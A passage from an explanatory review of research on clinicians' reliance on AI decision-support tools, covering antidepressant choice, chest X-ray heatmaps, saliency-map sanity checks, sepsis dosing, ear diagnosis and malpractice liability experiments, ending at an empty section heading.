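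The same prescribers wanted to adjust the recommendations to what a patient cared about, such as avoiding weight gain. Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with 22 physicians in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*. The physicians chose a drug for an invented patient and then saw simulated predictions of recovery and side effects. They changed their first choice in 33% of cases when they could set the importance of each outcome themselves, in 26% when they saw only the raw predictions, and in 16% when experts had set the importance of each outcome. These percentages correspond to about six, five and three changes, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The cases also had no agreed right answers, so we cannot tell whether the changes were improvements.

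### A tool that helped patients stay on treatment

PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool from the University of Oxford, puts the patient's preferences into the recommendation itself. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how it works. The developers used the records of 187,757 English patients to predict how someone with given characteristics would do on fluoxetine, a common antidepressant. They then used data from clinical trials to estimate how much better or worse the person would do on each of the other drugs:

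predicted result on drug X = predicted result on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

The tool makes similar predictions about stopping treatment and about side effects. Symptom improvement, the chance of stopping and side effects each count for a third of a drug's final rating, and the patient divides the side-effects third by choosing which side effects matter most. The clinician can rule out unsuitable drugs beforehand. The clinician and patient then see three options, each with its likely side effects and up to five dots showing how strongly the tool recommends it. A drug's name appears only after they select it. The process takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

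In a trial in Brazil, Canada and the UK, researchers randomly assigned 540 adults with depression to have their antidepressant chosen with the PETRUSHKA tool or in the usual way. After eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients (17%) in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking the drug, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in the other group. Allowing for chance, the relative reduction in the risk of stopping could range from 12% to 56%.

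Clinicians clearly took this tool into account. Under usual care, 52% of patients got sertraline. With PETRUSHKA, the most common drugs were mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine (*Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool*, Psychiatric News, 2026). Hiding the drug names may have helped, since a doctor cannot default to a favourite drug without knowing which option it is. In the 2021 experiment, clinicians saw the names from the start.

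It is less clear that patients got better. The groups' symptoms did not differ significantly at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, patients in the PETRUSHKA group rated their depression about two points lower on a 27-point scale, but fewer than half of the patients in each group provided that rating. Those patients knew how their drug had been chosen. Assessors who did not know this found no significant difference at either time. Knowing that a drug had been picked for them might also have given patients a reason to keep taking it.

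The trial also cannot show that the predictions caused the benefit. Some of them may be weak, because the developers were willing to use side-effect models that ranked patients only slightly better than chance. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told ConsultantLive that it would take a larger trial with a different design to separate the effect of asking patients about their preferences from that of other parts of the process. If most of the benefit came from the conversation, a printed list of side effects might help nearly as much.

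The trial does not measure over-reliance either, because it included no deliberately incorrect recommendations and nobody knows which patients would have done better on the drug their doctor would otherwise have chosen. In an interview with HCPLive (2026), Cipriani warned against trusting any such tool automatically, particularly for people unlike those whose data went into it.

The benefit appeared in primary care, where 16% of patients stopped their drug with PETRUSHKA and 28% without it. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports no significant difference among patients treated by psychiatrists. The researchers and Gregory Simon, who wrote an accompanying editorial, suggested that psychiatrists know the drugs well enough to need less help. That would fit the 2021 experiment, in which a mostly psychiatric sample gained almost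 nothing from correct advice. But subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 people, too few to show whether psychiatrists would benefit. Of those, five of 15 stopped with PETRUSHKA and three of 18 without it.

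## Chest images: explanations shown beside a biased or mistaken model

The feature lists in the antidepressant experiment could make almost any drug look suitable. A saliency map on an X-ray seems more likely to expose a mistaken model, and American regulators have counted on explanations to help in a similar way. The Food and Drug Administration has urged developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

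### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at Michigan had themselves suggested, in *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021), that clinicians might recognise when a model was using a misleading shortcut and discount its output. Their model for finding the cause of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient's lungs suddenly stop working properly, relied partly on pacemakers to diagnose heart failure. This could mislead it about patients who had heart failure but no pacemaker.

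A vignette study published in JAMA in December 2023 included 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals in 13 American states. Each participant saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, they assessed the first two patients without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap over the X-ray with each prediction, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

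Some predictions came from a standard model, trained to be reasonably accurate. Others came from models that the researchers had deliberately made biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. It was really a model for estimating age, so its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, outside the lungs. The researchers thought that clinicians would notice this and ignore the prediction. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

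| Prediction | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians were right 73% of the time without any AI. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps raised it by only 2.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy was also slightly higher when the standard model's predictions came with heatmaps, so there is little sign that heatmaps helped clinicians tell the two kinds of model apart. The gap in accuracy between standard and biased predictions was 14.2 points without heatmaps and 13.5 with them. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that the patients did not have.

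To recognise that the pneumonia model was unsound, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what had influenced the prediction, notice that they were on the bones, and not assume that the model had found something subtle. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Radiologists might have done better, but the study did not test them. The study was also an online survey, and its baseline rests on two patients per participant, always shown before the others. Because participants saw each patient only once, we cannot count how many correct diagnoses they abandoned.

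Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) later tried hiding the model's wrong predictions instead of explaining them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, they asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for similar patients. For some of them, the software replaced its wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers knew which predictions to hide because they already had the right diagnoses, and they hid a few correct predictions too so that the selection would be less perfect.

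| Decisions where the AI was usually wrong | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the unnecessary treatment but not the missed treatment. When the software showed nothing about an illness, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, much as Alberdi's readers may have done with unmarked mammograms. The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that they understood this assumption was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues compared each kind of AI support with no AI but didn't compare the two kinds with each other, so the five-point improvement from hiding predictions is uncertain.

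### The same advice from a radiologist and from an AI

Doctors might follow bad advice whether it comes from an AI or a person. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* by giving identical advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short history, and written findings with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from "CHEST-AI" and others from an experienced radiologist called Dr. S. Johnson. The researchers described both as performing as well as experts. For two of the eight patients, the suggested diagnosis was wrong and the findings were written to support it.

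Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses. They apparently followed the advice about as often even when they rated it lower, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask clinicians whether they trust a tool. Among the less specialised physicians, the label had no significant effect on ratings or diagnoses.

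Participants could partly tell when the advice was wrong. Radiologists rated wrong advice about a point lower than right advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. Both groups were also less confident when their final diagnosis was wrong, whereas confidence barely changed in the earache and antidepressant experiments.

Among radiologists, 28% accepted the wrong advice both times, 28% rejected it both times, and 44% accepted it once, so overall they accepted it about half the time. The same calculation gives about 62% for the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues call the people who accepted it both times "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a type of person. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting wrong advice each time, 25% would have accepted it twice and 25% not at all, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics the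 researchers measured predicted susceptibility.

The study scored accuracy leniently, giving participants credit for rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if their alternative was also wrong. Some of the agreement with wrong advice would have happened anyway, since several cases involved abnormalities in places that X-ray readers are known to overlook, such as behind the heart. The study can't measure how much, because nobody diagnosed the patients without advice.

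### Boxes against example images

In a study published in Radiology, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024) reused these eight cases to compare two types of explanation. They recruited 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Participants opened each X-ray before seeing the advice of a simulated AI, which was again right for six patients and wrong for two. The AI also gave a randomly chosen confidence level between 65% and 94%.

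One group saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. This is a local explanation because it concerns a single prediction. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. The researchers call this a global explanation because it describes the AI's general method of comparing images with standard examples.

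| | Box on the X-ray | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on advice, advice right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on advice, advice wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes led to more correct diagnoses when the advice was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. They also sped up decisions by about four seconds. The researchers combined agreement and speed into a measure called "simple trust", which is high when a physician quickly agrees with the advice. The boxes increased it by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians' confidence and their ratings of the AI's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so they may not have realised that the format was affecting them.

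A box saves the reader from searching the whole image, which helps when it surrounds a real abnormality. When the AI is wrong, the box draws the reader's attention to a patch of lung that may start to look suspicious. Prinster's team therefore warn that boxes could increase over-reliance. The diagnoses only weakly support this warning. Boxes raised accuracy by an estimated 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by an estimated 2.5 points when it was wrong, a net gain of five points for an AI that is right three times in four. But only 429 answers were given after wrong advice, so the true loss could be larger.

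When the advice was correct, boxes helped less specialised physicians only if the AI displayed high confidence, and radiologists only if it displayed low confidence. In a press release from the radiological society RSNA, Paul Yi, one of the study's senior researchers, urged developers to consider how different forms of explanation might affect reliance.

These physicians did worse with wrong advice than the physicians in Gaube's study did on the same cases, probably because they had to give the right diagnosis, not just reject the wrong one. Every group saw an explanation with the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether either format was better than no explanation. Gaube's team had made that comparison in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), but the advice in that study was correct.

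### How a saliency map is made

The boxes in that experiment were drawn by radiologists. Real software has to calculate its explanations from the model. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a score for each diagnosis. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one of those scores:

importance of a pixel = change in the pneumonia score ÷ tiny change in that pixel's brightness

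The software colours the pixels where the result is largest. Since such maps tend to be speckled, many tools use a coarser method called Grad-CAM. Partway through its calculation, the network has turned the X-ray into a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight according to how much it affects the pneumonia score, and then adds them up:

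heat at a place = (weight 1 × grid 1 at that place) + (weight 2 × grid 2 at that place) + ...

It discards negative values and stretches the result over the X-ray.

One common kind of network scores an image by averaging each grid and adding up the weighted averages. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out that for these networks, averaging the heat over the whole image, before discarding negatives, gives the score itself, apart from a constant. The map is therefore the score spread over the image and contains no independent evidence about whether the diagnosis is right. A model that wrongly gives pneumonia a high score will usually produce a map with a hot spot somewhere.

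A heat map gives a clinician reason to object if it highlights the collarbone, but it doesn't show what the model inferred from a highlighted area of lung. For example, if a patient has a tumour and the model diagnoses pneumonia, the map may highlight exactly the tumour. A radiologist who checks that area will find a real abnormality even though the diagnosis is wrong. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, one type of explanation helped users check individual lesions but not the logic the AI used to classify them.

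Some saliency maps hardly depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what it has learned. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones. If a map explains the model, it should look very different after either change.

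Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp, detailed maps, failed, and so did a version of Grad-CAM combined with it, because their maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. Two other methods gave mixed results. As the researchers scrambled the network's layers, the positive and negative values in these maps soon lost any relation to the originals, but the maps looked much the same, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been scrambled. These methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the shapes in the image show through. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced very similar pictures.

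The experiments used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but the danger clearly applies to X-rays too. A map that neatly outlines the heart and ribs might look like evidence that the model has learned anatomy when the map only traces the image. Passing the tests shows only that the map depends on what the model learned.

### Do the maps give errors away?

Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM again passed the randomisation test, but its maps were of little use for finding mistakes. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities the networks reported were false alarms. On a set of Stanford findings, the hottest point of the better network's map fell inside the correct area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists pointing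 to the same findings.

The researchers then measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest and checked whether that concentration separated correct findings from false alarms. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the better network, the maps scored 0.48 at the original hospital and 0.62 in Hanoi, while the network's confidence scored 0.65 and 0.69 respectively. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the findings cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting by the maps was slightly worse than keeping everything.

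This measure is crude, because a map centred on the wrong lung can score as well as one centred on the disease. No clinicians took part, and a radiologist might see more in the maps than the score does. Whether they do is less clear from recent studies with users, most of them small:

- In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also had saliency maps. The last step was not statistically significant.
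- Three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026). But they had already read the same 912 images once without it, and nobody did a second reading without the maps.
- With wrong AI diagnoses of genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, users' confidence fell by 0.154 on average if they saw a map and 0.056 if they didn't. That is the pattern designers hope for, though *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) warns that the standard errors are large.

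Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, compared eight formats for explaining AI diagnoses of chest X-rays in a survey of 33 physicians and medical students. Heatmaps scored 2.73 out of 5 for how understandable they were, below the 3.24 for no explanation at all. A box combined with a written report scored 4.18. Across all formats, participants trusted half of the false diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most errors. Each format came with only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, so the heatmap may just have had a harder case. (Written explanations bring their own problems: *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the format of a language model's explanation affected how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions.)

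The wider literature is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of explanations and performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

### The "false hope" argument

Supporters of explanations in medicine hoped that they would build trust, reveal how a model reached its decisions and reduce bias. Two years before the Michigan experiment, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods could not do this for an individual patient. An explanation may misrepresent the model, and the clinician has no good way to tell. Even when it is faithful, the clinician still has to work out why a highlighted region matters, and will tend to assume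 a medically sensible reason. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommended testing models thoroughly, both where they were developed and elsewhere, and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) made a similar case a few months earlier about explanations added after the fact to a model that remains a black box. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, the researchers say these explanations give users a false impression that they understand the model better, which they call "ersatz understanding".

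Defenders of explanations can cite good examples. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients had done better in the training data only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A doctor who relied on the prediction alone might send such a patient home, but a doctor who saw how the model used asthma would know something was wrong. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes an intensive care model in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted death, so its predictions could be badly wrong if visiting habits changed. Researchers have also used saliency maps to look for shortcuts in models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays.

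These examples answer a different question from the one Ghassemi's group raised. In the asthma and priest cases, the explanation named the feature, and anyone with medical knowledge could see the problem. A patch of colour on a bone is much harder to interpret. People who investigate a model before a hospital adopts it can also look at many predictions. An engineer who went through a hundred heatmaps from the Michigan pneumonia model would probably have wondered why they kept highlighting bones, while each clinician saw at most six patients with AI. So explanations can help people find a bad model and still fail to protect the patient a doctor is treating.

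*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) takes the middle position that explanations need not be exhaustive if they are sufficient for doctors and patients to understand the clinical implications. The standard depends on the risk. This is sensible, but someone has to find out which explanations are sufficient. The Michigan researchers expected their heatmaps to be sufficient, but they were not.

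Clinicians' preferences are not a safe guide to whether explanations help. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) considered heatmaps essential, and one said that a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". Given the Michigan results, extra confidence is a doubtful benefit unless it comes mainly when the model is right.

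Testing a model at the hospital that will use it can reveal problems that a heatmap would not show a doctor. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their better network on the Stanford X-rays, the share of patients with fluid in the lungs whom it flagged fell from 42% to under 1%. The test, which needed 720 labelled X-rays, showed that the network could still rank these patients fairly well but that the cut-off chosen at the first hospital no longer suited them.

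## When following the model helps, and when doctors ignore it

Most of the experiments described so far used planted errors, often at a far higher rate than a working system would produce. When a model is accurate, doctors can do worse by ignoring its advice than by following it. Judging whether they should follow it is hardest in intensive care, where nobody knows the right answer for a given patient.

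### Doses for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. A model called the AI Clinician recommends doses of both. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements over four hours and considers 25 dose combinations. It uses the records of about 17,000 patients to estimate which combination gives each group the best chance of survival, allowing for later treatment. When researchers began testing doctors' reactions to the model, no trial had shown that following its recommendations saves lives.

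In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe both drugs for patients from those records. Each doctor saw some patients without advice, some with the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, some with the AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and an explanation. The table shows how far the average dose with each kind of advice differed from the dose that doctors chose for the same patient without advice.

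| What doctors saw | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the differences with AI were statistically significant, and adding an explanation did not increase them. These figures don't include direction, so they don't show that doctors moved towards the recommendation. Any two groups of doctors would also differ a little by chance. The comparison with other doctors' doses is uneven too, because those doses were real and differed from the AI's.

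The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor can see from this list why the model put the patient in the group, but not why the dose suits the group. Some participants said the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely.

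### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The same team then built a more realistic test, with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of 38 physicians, who each assessed six patients and chose doses before and after seeing advice. The researchers wrote the advice and made it dangerous for two of each physician's patients, such as a large increase in vasopressor for someone with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

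Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and 29% of the safe ones. (The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that includes cases where the physician only asked for a senior opinion.) They were much better at telling good advice from bad than the doctors in the earache experiment. But these physicians had no time pressure and had already settled on a dose of their own, and the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, which made them easier to spot than moderately bad ones would be. Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily a mistake, since the physician might reasonably have preferred another dose.

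Even a physician who refuses a recommendation may move towards it. The researchers measured this as:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

If a physician first chooses 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and ends at 0.18, the influence is 0.08 ÷ 0.40, or 0.2. That physician has rejected the advice but still nearly doubled their original dose. Safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly in influence. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have caught the problem in a real unit.

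*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports data from the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked. The screen with the AI's output drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each of the four explanations on the screen drew 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a significant difference.

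Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect physicians from bad advice. They acknowledge that the experiment was a weak test of this. It had too few participants to detect a modest difference in attention, and each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more carefully could hardly have revealed the danger.

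### Taking part of the advice

Doctors can also accept only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four sepsis patients, one without AI and three with advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done for similar patients. Participants decided whether to start or increase each drug, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

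Their choices matched the AI's on both drugs about 42% of the time when they saw its advice. But the choices of clinicians who had not seen the advice matched it 33% of the time, so most of that agreement was coincidence. From the recordings, the researchers sorted participants by how they used the advice:

| Behaviour | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | Advice had no effect | Clinician switched fully to the AI's choice |
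|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiated | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Took all or nothing | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Always took some of it | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians switched completely to the AI's choice in only 12 of the 72 decisions. In another 15, they took part of the advice, for example by giving the recommended fluid but waiting to see whether the patient also needed a vasopressor. A study that recorded only agreement or disagreement would have missed these partial changes.

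Explanations led clinicians to rate the AI as more useful, but not to agree with it more often. The advice may have unsettled people without persuading them. Agreement with the usual choice of senior physicians fell from 63% without AI to 50% with it, but few of the unusual choices matched the AI's advice. With so few decisions, this could be due to chance.

The clinicians who ignored the model had credible reasons. Eleven participants wanted bedside information that the model lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs. Some of the recommended fluid doses were far smaller than any they would order, and one participant compared 75 ml over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eight expected the model to follow treatment guidelines. A model meant to improve on current practice may need to depart from those guidelines, but the clinicians had no trial evidence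 that this one was an improvement. Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest to appropriate reliance in this setting, but it is untested. The model's estimates are for combinations of doses, so a clinician who follows only half of a combination may be giving a treatment that the model didn't recommend and the clinician wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

### An accurate model for ear disease

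Researchers can judge reliance more directly when they know how accurate the model is. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees at a Korean hospital diagnosed 100 images alone, then again three months later with a real AI's answers. The main task was to choose between chronic ear infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The AI was right on 95 images and gave no confidence score, heatmap or other explanation with its answers.

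| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Correct with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it differed from their own | 50 of 76 | 157 of 187 | 188 of 236 |
| Correct after rejecting it | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 |

Altogether the AI contradicted the clinicians' first diagnosis 499 times. They accepted its answer in 395 of those cases (79%), and 379 of the accepted answers were right. When they rejected its answer, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of 104 cases. The clinicians therefore accepted the AI's answer too rarely, although the 79% alone might suggest automation bias.

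As in the invented example of 100 cases, always following an accurate model can produce more right answers than choosing when to follow it. To do better than the model, clinicians must be right more often than it is in the cases where they overrule it, and these clinicians were right less often. The published counts imply that the AI was right in about 445 of the 499 disagreements, while the clinicians, who accepted some of its answers and rejected others, were right in 412. The professors came closest to matching the AI. They were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, and would have been right in 12 to 14 of those cases if they had accepted its answer each time.

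The clinicians were still far from blind followers. Using the same counts, we can estimate the two switching rates that were almost equal in the earache, prescribing and endoscopy studies:

- When the clinician was wrong alone and the AI was right, the clinician switched to the right answer in 379 of about 445 cases (85%).
- When the clinician was right alone and the AI was wrong, the clinician switched to a wrong answer in 13 of 41 to 46 cases (about 30%).

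So clinicians can sometimes tell good advice from bad without an explanation. But the 30% figure comes from only five images, and the AI's mistakes on those may have been unusually obvious.

The total number of lost right answers is also misleading. Clinicians corrected 384 errors in the second session and lost 46 right answers, but in 33 of those 46 cases the AI had agreed with their correct first diagnosis, so bad advice cannot explain the loss. Yi and colleagues attribute these losses to the ordinary inconsistency of people reading the same image twice. Some of the 384 corrections may have the same cause, or may reflect what residents learned in the three months between sessions, since everyone read without AI first.

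Several features of the test favoured the AI. It was trained and tested on images from the same hospital. The researchers treated a diagnosis as correct when two specialists agreed on it and discarded images on which they differed, which probably removed many hard cases. If the model had learned those specialists' labelling habits, some of the professors' "errors" may have been differences of opinion. The test also left out completely normal ears. The AI might be less accurate at another hospital, as Chapagai's X-ray network was, and deferring to it would then help less.

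### Specialists who hold back

Like the endoscopists and antidepressant prescribers described earlier, the 223 dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues (2025) relied little on AI advice. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, an Australian survey, only 24.6% of dermatologists were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer, and 30.3% said its error rate would have to match that of the best dermatologist. That is a demanding standard for a second opinion, because a model that makes more mistakes than the best dermatologist can still help an average one, or any dermatologist who misdiagnoses different patients than it does.

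*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, which pooled 12 studies, found that AI improved the performance of clinicians at every level of training, but dermatologists improved least.

Explanations may help a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI predictions and 82.7% when the AI also explained them. The gain was statistically significant but uneven. While 34 participants improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

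### Who gets the blame

A doctor deciding whether to overrule a model may also think about being sued. Bettelheim's Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* reported in November 2026 that mock jurors were harder on radiologists who had disagreed with an AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the experiment, which appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025.

More than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one without AI and four that varied what the AI had found and whether jurors learned its error rate. In the brain-bleed case, the share who sided with the patient was:

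| What jurors heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. If real juries behave this way, radiologists have more incentive to accept an AI's alert than to dismiss it. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert risks heavier blame, while one who accepts a false alert usually gives the patient an extra scan, which is less likely to end in court. Bernstein worries that this will encourage unnecessary tests. Radiologists would also be blamed slightly less for missing something that the AI missed too, which would do nothing to discourage omission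 errors. Reluctance to use AI was not the legally safer failing in these cases, although Nagendran's team had assumed it would be because it leaves doctors with standard care.

Treatment decisions allow a clearer test, because researchers can vary the AI's advice separately from what the doctor did. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an American experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had published in 2021, and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whom a chemotherapy dose had harmed. The doctor had given either the standard dose or a non-standard one, with or against the AI's recommendation. The 1,202 American adults in the analysis rated how reasonable the decision was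 on a seven-point scale:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were rated 0.42 points higher when the AI supported their decision, whichever dose they gave, and 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose. A doctor who gave standard care against the AI's advice was therefore rated no higher than one who followed the AI's advice to depart from standard care. The 248 German physicians were more lenient overall, but they too gave their lowest rating to the doctor who had rejected advice to give standard care.

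These differences are small and come from online ratings of one invented case. Nobody deliberated with other jurors or heard opposing lawyers. Many people, including nearly half of the Americans, dropped out or failed attention checks.

Doctors appear to lower their risk of being blamed for a missed diagnosis if they read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In another experiment by Bernstein's group, jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes two versions of the case, in which the radiologist read the scan either once, with the AI's result visible, or twice, first without it and then with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors faulted the radiologist after one reading and 53% after two. But reading a scan twice takes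 more time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for buying the software.

It is not yet clear how much legal fears change what doctors do. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. The mock-jury experiments measured how other people would judge such doctors but did not test whether radiologists who worry about lawsuits accept more wrong alerts.

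## Time pressure and contradicting outcomes: pathologists and treating physicians

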